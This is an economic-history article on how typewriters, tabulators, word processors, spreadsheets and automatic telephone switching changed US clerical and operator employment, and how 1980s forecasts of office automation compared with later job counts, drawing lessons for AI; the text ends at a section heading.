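Machines have taken over clerks' tasks many times, and US census counts provide a long record of how many office jobs there were afterwards. Because the job categories changed at nearly every census, *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) converts the figures for 1950 to 1980 to the 1970 census definitions. The table gives some of the results, in thousands of workers.

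| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 1,006 | 1,539 | 2,876 | 4,058 |
| Typists | 61 | 548 | 1,042 | 800 |
| Stenographers | 429 | 283 | 136 | 92 |
| File clerks | 118 | 152 | 383 | 316 |
| Keypunch operators | 75 | 169 | 290 | 382 |
| Tabulating-machine operators | 10 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Computer operators | 1 | 2 | 125 | 392 |
| Bookkeepers | 744 | 973 | 1,633 | 1,804 |
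| All clerical workers | 6,876 | 9,575 | 13,856 | 19,119 |

The conversion relied on samples of people whose jobs the Census Bureau had classified under both an old system and a new one, and Hunt and Hunt could not say how accurate it was. The figures for typists look the least reliable. The reported number of typists rose ninefold in the 1950s, probably in part because the census had changed how it separated them from secretaries.

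### Typewriters

In the nineteenth century, copy clerks turned dictation or rough drafts into finished business letters by hand, at about 30 words a minute. Remington staged a contest to show that a typist could reach 100. According to Forked Lightning, a typist could also make several copies at once with carbon paper.

Bernard's *Science, Technology, & Progress* describes clerks before the American Civil War as almost apprentice bosses, who drafted letters, kept the books and hoped to run a firm one day. Copy clerks had the lowest job in the office and no such prospects, so few men objected when employers gave the typewriter to women.

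Rashid (2025), in *Keys to Upward Mobility*, counts 1,866 stenographers, typists and secretaries in the 1880 census and 1.2 million in 1940. Women's share rose from 12% to 93% over that period. Histories that group the occupations differently put the 1880 share at 40%, but few people held these jobs then, and both groupings give about three-quarters by 1900. Typists and secretaries grew from under 0.5% of all US workers in 1900 to 3% in 1950. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that growth in clerical work helped make up for the jobs that automatic telephone exchanges eliminated between 1920 and 1940.

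Rashid concludes that the typewriter replaced very few workers and mostly created new jobs. This is hard to check because the census counted copy clerks together with other clerks, a much larger group in which any job losses from the typewriter would be hard to see. But general clerical work also kept growing, so any losses were small compared with the gains.

The new jobs paid better than women's other options but rarely led to promotion. A typist in New York could earn up to $20 a week in 1888, against $17.70 for a woman who taught school, though women in clerical work earned about half as much as men. In Marketplace's *How the typewriter propelled women into the office*, the economic historian Elyce Rotella explains that a clerkship had been a stepping stone for men, whereas women seldom rose above typing. Most offices refused to hire married women and dismissed women who married, so most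 typists stayed only a few years.

### Tabulating machines

Hollerith's tabulator took over counting and created a new job, preparing the cards. For the 1890 census, one clerk punched a card for each person, with holes in set positions for facts such as age and birthplace. Another clerk placed the card in a press, where pins passed through the holes and completed electrical circuits. This moved the counters forward. Life insurers, which had to keep statistics on huge numbers of policies, were among the early business customers.

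Punching the cards took far more labour than running the tabulator. In 1950 the United States had nearly eight keypunch operators for every tabulating-machine operator. Computers then replaced most tabulating-machine operators, whose number fell from 26,937 in 1960 to 3,345 in 1980. Early business computers also read punched cards, so the number of keypunch operators more than doubled over the same period. The number of computer operators, who ran the equipment in data-processing departments, rose from 868 in 1950 to about 392,000 in 1980, or just over 400,000 on the 1980 census's own definitions.

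Together these three occupations employed 86,000 people in 1950 and 777,000 in 1980. These figures exclude programmers and systems analysts, whom the census classed as professionals. The census counted 12,000 computer specialists in 1960 and 2.5 million in 2000.

Tabulator operators almost disappeared between 1960 and 1980, while the combined number of keypunch and computer operators more than quadrupled. The totals don't show whether any tabulator operators became computer operators or whether younger people took the new jobs. Women's share of computer operator jobs rose from 38% in 1972 to 63% in 1982, according to Hunt and Hunt.

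### Word processors

"Word processing" began as a way of organising typists. Ulrich Steinhilper, who sold typewriters for IBM in Germany, is usually credited with the term, and the idea caught on in American offices in the early 1970s. Its main machine was a typewriter that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. The typist corrected mistakes by backspacing and typing over them, and the machine then typed a clean copy by itself at about 175 words a minute.

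Word-processing equipment cost thousands of dollars, and firms wanted to keep it busy. IBM and writers on office management urged them to move typing from individual secretaries to specialists in a central pool. By one estimate, secretaries spent only about a fifth of their time typing. One operator in Evanston, Illinois, wrote to a trade magazine that she had the lowest salary in her office, that other staff regarded the operators as part of the machines, and that two-thirds of the operators had left within a year. She also predicted that easy corrections would lead to endless rewriting.

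The number of typists fell by 23% between 1970 and 1980. Word processors can explain only part of that decline. Hunt and Hunt cite a survey suggesting that even in late 1982 only about a quarter of secretaries had direct access to one. The number of secretaries rose by nearly 1.2 million in the same decade, and some typists may have been retitled as secretaries.

Counting typists, secretaries and stenographers together is safer than counting them separately. By Hunt and Hunt's figures, the three made up 2.6% of all workers in 1950, 5.3% in 1970 and 5.1% in 1980. The long rise in their share had therefore stopped before personal computers were common.

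Computers with screens later let managers type for themselves. Manthorpe's mother, a secretary, went on maternity leave in 1982 and came back to find the bosses had started doing their own typing. In 2023 the United States still had about 1.8 million secretaries and administrative assistants, not counting legal and medical ones, but it had about 45,000 typists, down from 250,000 around 2000.

The fall in the number of typists therefore overstates how much of their work machines took over. Word processors automated retyping, but someone still had to type each letter the first time, and that task passed from typists to managers. Based on the number of typists, one would conclude that typing is almost fully automated, though people probably type more now than they did in 1970. Some of the time saved went into better documents. Manthorpe notes that a 1996 British study found secretaries were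 typing less but employers expected much higher quality and accuracy.

### Spreadsheets

With a spreadsheet, people no longer had to rework a budget by hand each time one assumption changed. Accountants, analysts and managers could use it at their own desks, so running spreadsheets never became a separate occupation, as typing and operating tabulators had.

Employment counts only loosely fit the idea that the spreadsheet took work from bookkeepers and created it for accountants and analysts. Bookkeepers rose from 1.3% of US workers in 1950 to 2.1% in 1970, then fell to 1.8% in 1980. VisiCalc went on sale only in 1979, so it cannot have started the fall in their share. Mainframes, which were already doing payroll and billing, are a likelier cause.

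The later fall in clerical jobs was much steeper. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, found that secretarial jobs and back-office jobs such as billing and financial processing had fallen by more than half since 1990 as a share of all US jobs. Over the same period, jobs for managers and business analysts grew rapidly. Business occupations rose from 4.4% of employment in 2012 to 5.8% in 2022, though Deming and his co-authors suspect that some supervisors were simply retitled as managers.

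The number of accountants was also growing long before the spreadsheet. The census counted 39,000 accountants and auditors in 1910 and 1.8 million in 2000, a rise from 0.1% to 1.4% of all workers. Larger firms, more complicated tax law and stricter financial regulation all created work for them. The spreadsheet probably helped, but these counts can't separate its effect from the others.

Computers also raised pay for some clerks and lowered it for others. Manthorpe describes how the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simplest work, such as data entry, and left the problems that required judgement. Fewer people could do what remained, so employment fell but wages rose. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as working out prices, and kept mostly physical ones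 that almost anyone could do, so their wages fell.

Marcus Dillender and Eliza Forsythe studied job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary, employers who adopted new technology asked office workers for more skill and experience and did not reduce the duties of the job, which is closer to what happened to the accounting clerk.

### One worker in eight

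According to Forked Lightning, the share of US workers in office and administrative support peaked at 12.7% in 1980 and was 6.8% in 2022. Hunt and Hunt's figure for 1980 is 19.6%, about 50% higher.

The two sources count different people as clerks. *Forked Lightning* counts three groups: financial clerks, secretaries and typists, and other back-office workers such as proofreaders and data-entry keyers. Hunt and Hunt use the 1970 census's much longer list, which also includes cashiers, mail carriers, stock clerks, telephone operators and teachers' aides. Cashiers numbered 1.7 million. The 1980 census moved them to sales, and on its new list the clerical total drops from 19.1 million to 16.9 million, or about 17% of workers. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a summary of Dillender and Forsythe's study, gives the same figure for the peak.

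| Who counts as a clerk | Earliest share | 1980 | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, secretarial and back-office workers (Forked Lightning) | not given | 12.7% | 6.8% (2022) |
| Office and administrative support (NBER) | under 12% (1950) | about 17% | about the 1950s level (2019) |
| 1970 census list, with cashiers (Hunt and Hunt) | 12.0% (1950) | 19.6% | not given |
| 1950 census list, with cashiers | 5.2% (1910) | 19.3% | 17.4% (2000) |

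The three series that run past 1980 all fall, but by very different amounts. Forked Lightning's drops by almost half and NBER's by about a third, while the one on the 1950 list was only a tenth lower by 2000. The turning point is also uncertain, since a US Bureau of Labor Statistics summary shows office work's share rising only until 1970. Some of the work may have continued under new names. Manthorpe suggests that staff in human resources, compliance and business operations now do much of the coordination that clerks used to do.

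The number of clerical jobs can rise while their share of employment falls. On the 1950 list, the share peaked in 1980, but the number of clerical workers kept rising, from 18.8 million that year to 22.6 million in 2000. The narrower groups in Forked Lightning did shrink, but by less than their falling shares suggest. Total US employment grew by roughly three-fifths between 1980 and 2022, so the number of people in those jobs probably fell by only about a seventh.

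The decline has sped up, however. Deming and his co-authors found that the share of jobs in office and administrative support fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the decade after. The second figure is close to farming's rate of decline, which was 20–25% a decade for a century, though farming started with far more jobs. Nearly all of the decline in office work happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a fast decline after that date would not by itself be evidence that generative AI caused a break.

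### Why clerks multiplied and then declined

A typist at 100 words a minute did the work of about three copyists, so firms could have produced the same number of letters with about a third as many people. But cheaper documents made it worth recording things that nobody had written down before, such as meetings, telephone calls and customers' details. Someone had to type, copy and file each new record. In Deming's account, demand for records grew faster than the machines saved labour, so the number of clerks rose.

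Patents give some support for this. Deming and his co-authors describe research by Autor and others that links patents to the new job titles census-takers recorded from 1940 onwards. Between 1940 and 1980, clerks were highly exposed to inventions that made workers more productive and widened what they did, while factory production workers were highly exposed to inventions that replaced them.

The personal computer made documents cheaper still, but that no longer implies more clerks, because digital files removed the tasks that used to grow with every extra document. A typist can correct a digital page without retyping it, and an extra copy costs almost nothing. Anyone can search the files by keyword, date or folder, whereas a sheet of paper can sit in only one place. Twice as many letters meant twice as much filing on paper but mean hardly any more on a disk, so growth in the number of documents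 cannot bring back the filing jobs.

Deming's explanation fits the period after 1980 better than the decade before it. The number of file clerks fell by 17% in the 1970s, when few offices stored letters digitally, and bookkeepers and secretarial workers were already a shrinking share of employment. Copiers and mainframes may have started these declines, which continued with personal computers.

Clerks' share of the workforce grew for about a century as office machines improved, but it has shrunk over the past four decades as the machines kept improving. People who expect AI to continue the historical trend therefore need to say which of the two they mean.

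### Firms, schools and industries

Bernard argues that office machines sold poorly until employers reorganised the work around them. After the Civil War, mergers produced firms with thousands of employees and branches in many cities, and managers split the all-round clerk's job into narrow, routine ones. Rashid's sales figures suggest a similar order. Sales of the Remington typewriter took off only around 1887, when they reached 14,000 machines, mostly to businesses that by then had far more records to keep.

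The supply of educated women mattered too. Rashid finds that states with compulsory schooling laws by 1900 later had more female typists, but not more male ones. She also finds that the 49 counties with a chapter of the Women's Christian Association before 1880 later had more female typists than other counties. These chapters and the related YWCAs offered the first typing courses for women. The first course in New York, in 1881, had eight students, and preachers denounced it from the pulpit.

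Women entered typing much faster than other office work, which schooling alone would not explain. In Rotella's study of offices between 1870 and 1930, the rise in women's share of clerical jobs closely matched the adoption of new machines and routines. She argues that the new methods reduced the need for skills specific to one firm. Employers therefore probably lost less when a typist left to marry. Bookkeeping is a partial exception, because women's share of bookkeepers, cashiers and accountants rose from under 6% in 1880 to just over half in 1930 although the typewriter was not central to the job. Adding machines did affect it, however.

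The historian Hoke points out that typewriters and female secretaries spread rapidly at the same time, and asks how far one caused the other. Rashid quotes Hoke's view that offices were expanding anyway, so women filled new jobs instead of replacing men in existing ones.

Rashid tries to isolate the effect of demand for typists on women's employment. She combines each county's mix of industries in 1880, before most offices had typewriters, with the national growth in typists in each industry up to 1920. A county with many insurers and law firms would be expected to gain more typists than a farming county, regardless of how many local women wanted office work. She estimates that each extra percentage point of typists, relative to the county's original workforce, raised the share of women in the labour force by 1.1 to 2.1 points. She calculates that without the typewriter, 1.7 million fewer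 women would have been in the labour force in 1920.

That is nearly three times the 584,000 women who were typists that year. Part of the gap is an indirect effect. As White women left housework for offices, Black women, who had much less chance of an office job, entered domestic service to replace them. But the method also measures the effect of having more typists, whatever the cause. If insurers would have hired more clerks even without the typewriter, as Bernard's account suggests, the estimate overstates the machine's effect by including work that came from the growth of large firms.

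Hunt and Hunt divide the 4 million clerical jobs that the United States gained between 1972 and 1982, at the end of clerical work's rise, into three parts. About 3 million would have appeared if clerical work had grown in line with the whole economy. Another 600,000 came from the faster growth of industries that employ many clerks. At most 450,000 came from a rise in the proportion of clerks within industries, where office machines should have had their most direct effect. This last number should have been negative if the machines had been saving more clerical labour than they created.

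The result depends on the decade. Clerical employment rose by 12.2 million between 1950 and 1980, and growth in total employment accounts for only about 40% of that. The rest came from a rising clerical share of jobs, which could reflect machines, changing industries or both. These three factors aren't independent either. If cheaper record-keeping helped banks serve more customers, office machines caused some of the growth of banking.

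Manthorpe reports that around 1984 clerical and secretarial workers made up about 18% of the workforce in the United States, 17–18% in Britain and 16% in France. These countries had different economic policies, so the similar shares suggest a common cause. Office machines could be that cause, but all three countries also had large organisations and growing service industries.

Finance is the clearest case of machines reducing the need for clerks before 1982. Hunt and Hunt found that clerks' share of the finance workforce fell, which they take as a sign that technology was displacing them. But the number of clerks still rose, because the growth of banks and insurers outweighed this effect by more than six to one.

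## How automatic switching replaced telephone operators

Counts of typists and bookkeepers reflect both the effect of office machines and the growth of the banks and insurers that bought them. Telephone exchanges allow a cleaner test because automatic switching took over one task, connecting local calls, and in most cities it began on a single day that the local newspaper reported. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross have used those dates in two studies. The one already mentioned follows the workers. The other, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), examines why AT&T, which ran most American telephones, took so long to automate.

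### Connecting a call

In a manual exchange, every subscriber's line ended at a switchboard. When someone wanted to make a call, a light came on and an "A" operator asked for the number. In a small town she could often connect the call herself by running a cord to the other subscriber's socket. Usually she passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection, sometimes after a "tandem" operator had found a line to another exchange. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets, while other operators handled long-distance calls, looked up numbers and dealt with faults.

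With automatic switching, the caller dials the number one digit at a time. Each turn of the dial sends an electrical signal that moves a mechanical selector at the exchange, and the selectors work in sequence until the circuit reaches the right telephone. The machine makes the connection, but the caller now enters the number, much as managers later did their own typing.

Manual switching became harder as cities grew. N subscribers have N(N − 1)/2 possible connections between them, so 10,000 subscribers have about 50 million and 45,000 have more than a billion. Operators in large cities had to learn more exchange names, reach more sockets and pass calls to other operators more often. AT&T's need for operators therefore grew faster than its network. In 1930 an employee warned in a memo that, at the current rate of growth, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within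 a few years.

### Thirty years to the first dial telephone

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic switching in March 1889. According to legend, the local operator was a competitor's wife, who was diverting his calls. A few independent telephone companies bought his system, especially for rural exchanges that could not staff a switchboard around the clock. AT&T began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902 but did not introduce its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia.

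For much of that time the machines were not good enough. AT&T's early trials produced no real savings and did not improve on the service operators gave. By 1917 the equipment could match operators' speed and accuracy, and the company's engineers recommended it for large cities, where they expected it to cut the number of operators by 70–80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that interdependence also caused delay, because switching affected almost everything else the company did. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, bills and prices for a system in which an operator answered every call. Before a city could dial, the company had to:

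- make and distribute new telephones, and teach customers to use them through newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations
- rewire the exchange, and sometimes put up a new building
- find other ways to time calls, write bills, give out numbers and handle emergencies
- train maintenance staff, and hire temporary operators for jobs that were about to disappear
- persuade regulators to approve new prices, since wages had become capital costs

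Even a small detail like numbering could hold up automatic switching. In a city with several exchanges, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only ten numbered positions. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name.

In the two economists' simple model, a firm carries out several activities, all of which share one task, in this case switching. A machine makes any task cheaper, but the firm also saves money when switching and the tasks around it are all manual or all automatic. Suppose an activity consists of switching and one other task, and costs 85 cents when people do both. A machine saves 10 cents on each task, and mixing the two methods adds 15 cents. If the firm mechanises only switching, the activity costs 90 cents, 5 cents more than before. If it mechanises both tasks,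 the activity costs 65 cents, but the firm has to pay for new equipment throughout the business. It may therefore wait for years and then mechanise everything at once.

This model assumes the cost of a mismatch, which nobody has measured for AT&T. The payroll does show that automatic switching affected more jobs than the operators'. After a city converted, its telephone company employed roughly 10% more female clerks, 14% more electrical engineers and 7% more mechanics than it otherwise would have, and 10% fewer electricians.

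Interdependence probably mattered most to companies that already had a large manual network. In 1904, fifteen years before Norfolk, AT&T's engineers went to study automatic exchanges run by independent companies in Chicago, Dayton and other cities. Those companies had far less to rebuild, which supports the argument that new firms can adopt a technology without the reorganisation that established ones need. However, AT&T still had 79% of American telephones by the early 1930s.

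### Sixty years to the last one

AT&T finished converting its local service to automatic switching on 4 June 1978, when callers on Santa Catalina Island, a community of about 2,000 people off California, began dialling their own local calls. The Depression and wartime limits on copper had each slowed the conversion, but only for a few years.

Feigenbaum and Gross find that a city's size was the best predictor of when it converted. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Small towns had less to gain because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of subscribers. Doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the possible connections, though the savings would grow by less because people don't call everyone in the directory. Small towns had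 to wait for better equipment or more subscribers.

AT&T also converted slowly because its regional companies decided when to change each exchange, and preparation took two or three years. The timing could look arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get them until March 1939.

### Comparing converted and unconverted cities

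Accidents of timing like this let researchers measure what automation did to workers. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates of conversion in an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and matched them to the complete US censuses of 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940. Their main sample is 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted by 1940. They left out larger cities, which AT&T usually converted a district at a time.

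The method compares changes in young women's employment between cities that converted to dial service and similar cities that still had manual exchanges. If the share of young women with jobs rose by three percentage points in both Lawrence and the comparison cities, the estimated effect of dial service is zero. This works only if employment would have changed similarly in both groups without the conversion. The two economists found that it had done so before conversion, and their results held when they allowed for each city's expected job growth.

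The number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city converted to automatic switching, and it did not recover. These figures cover white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired from. The company employed no Black operators until after 1940. The companion study, which includes all female operators in that age range and allows for different trends in each state, finds a smaller fall of roughly 40%.

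Across the converted cities, automatic switching removed nearly 2% of young women's jobs. Up to 40% of operators left each year and had to be replaced, so many more women lost a possible first job. The study estimates that nearly 14% of white American women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

### The young women who came later

Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the dial changed the employment rate of later groups of young women by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs equalled only 0.66% of all young women, so they can't exclude, at 95% confidence, that employment fell by as much as the number of jobs lost. Their best estimate is still close to zero, and they found the same in larger cities and among women aged 26 to 35.

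The table shows how the share of working young women in each job changed in converted cities. The shares add up to 100%, so a fall in the operators' share had to raise the combined share of other jobs. The last column gives the gain each job would have had if it had grown in proportion to its size.

| Job | Change (percentage points) | Change if growth had been proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | |
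| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +0.06 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | +0.18 |
| Beauty-parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 | +0.15 |
| Office-machine operators | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 | +0.07 |

The results for sales clerks and other office clerks are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Restaurants account for more than half of the shift and secretarial work for about a third, so clerical jobs were not the main replacement. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into secretarial work, which paid about as well as the switchboard, while teenagers were more likely to go into restaurant work. Based on what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940, the jobs of those aged 16 to 20 paid about 2% less after conversion, and the older group's paid about the same.

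This is one of the few measured examples of reinstatement. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for example, which was familiar work in a new setting, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. The economists suspect that some employers had already wanted such workers but had been unable to compete with the telephone company for them.

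They also tested other explanations. Cheaper calls can't have stimulated the local economy, because telephone companies usually raised their prices when they converted. Dialling also saved businesses little time, less than an hour and a half per telephone a year. The numbers of electricians, car mechanics and lorry drivers did not rise, although they should have if electricity or motor vehicles had arrived at the same time. Young white women did not push other groups out of secretarial or restaurant work. They found no general fall in wages, but wage data exist only for 1939 and are consistent with a change of 10% in either direction.

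This evidence for reinstatement is indirect. Offices everywhere were hiring more typists, so an industry that hired its first typists in a city could have been following a national trend that had just reached that city. The comparison with unconverted cities should remove most of that trend. The study found no similar growth in waitress jobs in new industries, so reinstatement can explain only the smaller part of the shift.

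### The women already at the switchboard

The operators who lost their jobs did worse. They were hard to trace from one census to the next because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists built on the website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years, roughly one in six of those they were looking for. They weighted the results to make the sample more representative. Where possible, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, and they did the same in cities that had not converted.

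Ten years later, people who had been operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as telephone-company operators than those in unconverted cities. They were about 4 points less likely to have a job at all, or about 7 points if they had been over 25. Those who still worked were 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and about 10 points more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Their occupations paid about 5% less than those of former operators in unconverted cities.

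These averages include many women who would have left anyway. Most operators were young, and only about four in ten of the women in the sample, operators or not, were working ten years later. Older operators had more to lose, since for them the switchboard could be a career. The gaps between censuses also hide short-term hardship. In a US Women's Bureau survey published in 1933, 18 of 78 displaced operators were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere, leaving 27 in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

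Conversable Economist's *Telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024) notes that people often cite telephone operators to show that workers manage to move to new jobs, but that this account lacks detail. The detail matters for Cochrane's argument about the typing pool, which used national totals. New jobs replaced the operators' jobs, but often went to other women. A city's employment rate could look healthy while the operators who had lost their jobs were still worse off ten years later.

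### Abrupt in each city, gradual in the nation

Connecting the wires to the new equipment took a few minutes. When a city converted, machines took over nearly all local switching from people at once, but the country as a whole changed slowly. The table combines census counts with the share of dial telephones in the Bell System, AT&T's network of local companies.

| Year | Operators at telephone companies | Operators in other industries | Bell telephones with dial service |
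|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | almost none |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | almost none |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 60% |

If each telephone counts as one unit of the switching task, machines took over about 3.5% of the country's remaining manual telephones a year in the 1920s and about 5% a year in the 1930s, even though a machine could do almost all of the task.

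The number of operators rose through the first decade of conversion because the network was growing too, then fell in the 1930s and rose again. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history wiki, puts AT&T's peak at more than 350,000 operators in the late 1940s, about thirty years after Norfolk. Some of the later growth may reflect the wartime halt to new dial equipment, and long-distance and collect calls still needed an operator.

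Conversable Economist reports that offices, factories and hotels employed perhaps a million more operators in 1950, which would make one working woman in thirteen an operator. That is hard to reconcile with the census, which counted only 41,200 operators outside the telephone industry in 1940. The higher figure may include receptionists and clerks who answered a switchboard among other duties.

Machines took over the simple local calls that AT&T had given to beginners, leaving the remaining operators with long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which needed experience. Between 1920 and 1940, young white American-born women fell from 69% of telephone-company operators to 28%, and their number fell from about 92,000 to about 42,000. Telephone companies had more operators in total in 1940 than in 1920, so the totals alone do not show how few first jobs remained at the switchboard.

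### How far the case carries over to AI

Semafor used the switchboard in March 2026 to argue that the lag between AI displacing jobs and creating new ones will last longer than people expect. The two studies support only part of this. The long lag came before the job losses, because AT&T took decades to displace its operators. In the converted cities, young women seem to have found other work quickly, and the lasting harm fell on women already working as operators.

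AT&T was also unusual because it was a regulated monopoly. Regulators limited its return on capital, which can weaken the incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that the rules encouraged automation, because the company could use its spending on equipment to justify higher prices. They add that a competitor with a smaller market would have gained less from the machines. They also point to Britain and Australia, which both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912 and closed their last manual ones in 1976 and 1991, respectively. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither shows how quickly a competitive industry would have changed. Banks and insurers deciding whether to use AI have rivals, so some may automate sooner than AT&T did.

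Copying software is much easier than rewiring an exchange, but many of the obstacles to automatic switching had little to do with wiring. An AI that settles insurance claims has to work with the insurer's records, payments, audits and legal duties, and the insurer may gain little until it changes those too. The companion study suggests that this need for wider changes is why firms adopted AI quickly for self-contained tasks, such as detecting card fraud, and more slowly for drug discovery. That comparison dates from 2023, when AI could do much less without human help.

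The difference in breadth is harder to dismiss. Dial switching eliminated about 2% of young women's jobs in each city and left almost all the others unchanged. Operators typically had a high-school education, clear handwriting and quick arithmetic, which suited them to office work, and offices were hiring. Feigenbaum and Gross think adjustment should be easier today, since most automation will take longer and give young people time to choose other careers. That argument assumes other careers will be available, but Amodei worries that AI will reach them at the same time, and no city in the study experienced anything like that.

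Whether young women found other work after a city converted to automatic switching depended on the local economy, even though the machines did the same task everywhere. Young women's employment fell after conversion in cities where the first years of the Depression had been most severe and fewer employers were hiring, and it fell more where the slump was worse. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men.

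## How forecasts of office automation made in the 1980s turned out

Decades after telephone switching was automated, Feigenbaum and Gross worked out how it had affected operators. In the 1980s, several economists forecast how computers would affect clerks, and enough time has passed to check those forecasts against official job counts.

The forecasters of the 1980s were reviving an older argument. According to a history by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, some observers in the 1950s and 1960s expected computers to cause massive job losses. Congress held hearings and a presidential commission investigated, but the issue faded when unemployment fell to 3.5% in the late 1960s, then returned with the microprocessor. In *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that forecasters disagreed about the long run, and it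 could not say which side was more likely to be right. About 45 million Americans worked in offices, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985).

The number of clerks fell between 1981 and 1982, which Hunt and Hunt say had not happened in the previous quarter of a century. But the fall came during the deepest recession since the 1930s, so nobody could tell whether the machines or the recession had caused it.

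### The forecasts

The official forecast predicted the least disruption. *Occupational Employment Projections Through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983) projected that clerical jobs would grow by 26%, from 19.0 million in 1982 to 24.0 million in 1995, while all jobs would grow by 25%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, where the three worked, first forecast each industry's output and the workers it would need. It then divided those workers among occupations using staffing ratios, the proportions of an industry's workforce in each job. Analysts adjusted the ratios by judgement to allow for new technology.

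Hunt and Hunt split this forecast into the same three parts as the growth of 1972 to 1982.

| Source of new clerical jobs | 1972–82, actual | 1982–95, Bureau's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the whole economy | about 3 million | 5.25 million |
| Faster growth of industries with many clerks | about 600,000 | 295,000 |
| Changes in staffing ratios | at most 450,000 | −588,000 |

The last row shows the effect the Bureau expected office machines to have. Clerks had been a growing share of workers within industries, and the Bureau expected that share to start shrinking. Clerical work was the only large occupational group for which it forecast such a reversal. The past figure may be too high, because more factory workers than clerks lost their jobs in the 1982 recession, which alone raises clerks' share of the remaining jobs.

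The Nobel prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief and his colleague Faye Duchin expected a much bigger change. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), they used an input-output model, which lists the goods and services each industry buys from the others, and the workers of each kind it employs, to make one unit of output. They adjusted the figures for the spread of computers up to 2000 and calculated how many workers the economy would need. Their main results projected that clerical jobs would fall by 1.4% between 1982 and 1995 while all jobs grew by 34%, reducing clerks' share of employment from 16.8% to 12.4%.

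Much of this came from Leontief and Duchin's assumption that a word processor saves 80% of a typist's time, so that one typist does the work of five. Hunt and Hunt traced this figure to a short, unsigned article in a 1978 trade magazine. The other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited found much smaller savings. One, of a Wall Street law firm, supported savings of up to 50%, which would double a typist's output. Another, of a research organisation, found savings of 20%, which would raise output by a quarter.

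They also assumed that 70% of typists would have word processors by 1990. Together the two assumptions cut the typing labour needed for a given amount of output by 56%. For secretaries, the cut is about 22% at the same rate of adoption, because in the model 24% of them type full time and the rest type for a fifth of their day.

Leontief and Duchin's model allowed no productivity gains except those from computers, so it forecast 46% more farmers. That inflated its forecast of total employment and made clerks' share look smaller. The version that produced these results also could not have shown mass unemployment, because Leontief and Duchin scaled demand to fit the available workforce. Their book concludes that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, partly because building the computers would take workers.

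In *Forecasting the Impact of Office Automation on Clerical Employment, 1985–2000* (1985), David Roessner of Georgia Tech reported on a study of banking and insurance whose method resembles much of today's work on AI. His team broke clerical jobs into six functions, such as input, processing and monitoring, and estimated how much time new technology would save on each. They checked their technology forecast with a Delphi exercise, which polls experts repeatedly until their answers converge.

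Roessner expected machines that read print and understand speech to be in wide use by 1992, and artificial intelligence to produce "self-generating" software by 1998. Roessner also forecast that clerical jobs in the two industries would peak around 1990 and then fall from 2.2 million to 1.4 million by 2000, even though the amount of work would keep growing.

### Hunt and Hunt's reply

The National Commission for Employment Policy, a US government body, published Hunt and Hunt's review of these forecasts in February 1986. They found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly, and expected them to grow at an average or slightly below-average rate.

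They objected mainly to how the forecasts treated demand. Leontief and Duchin took the Bureau's forecast of demand, which assumed modest technical change, and combined it with an assumption of radical change in the office. Roessner extended past growth in a straight line. But if computers make an insurance policy much cheaper to administer, insurers can cut prices, sell more policies and invent new kinds. Each policy may also need more paperwork than before. Word processors make it easier to redraft a letter, so people redraft more. Leontief and Duchin had considered this and assumed that good management would stop it.

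Hunt and Hunt also thought both studies ignored the costs of maintenance, training and breakdowns. They scorned the idea of basing policy on AI, "a technology which has been kicking around research labs since the 1950s".

Porter (1987), in *A Two-Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment*, weighed the labour that machines save against the extra work they generate, and his panel of experts still forecast modest declines in employment.

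### The count in 1995

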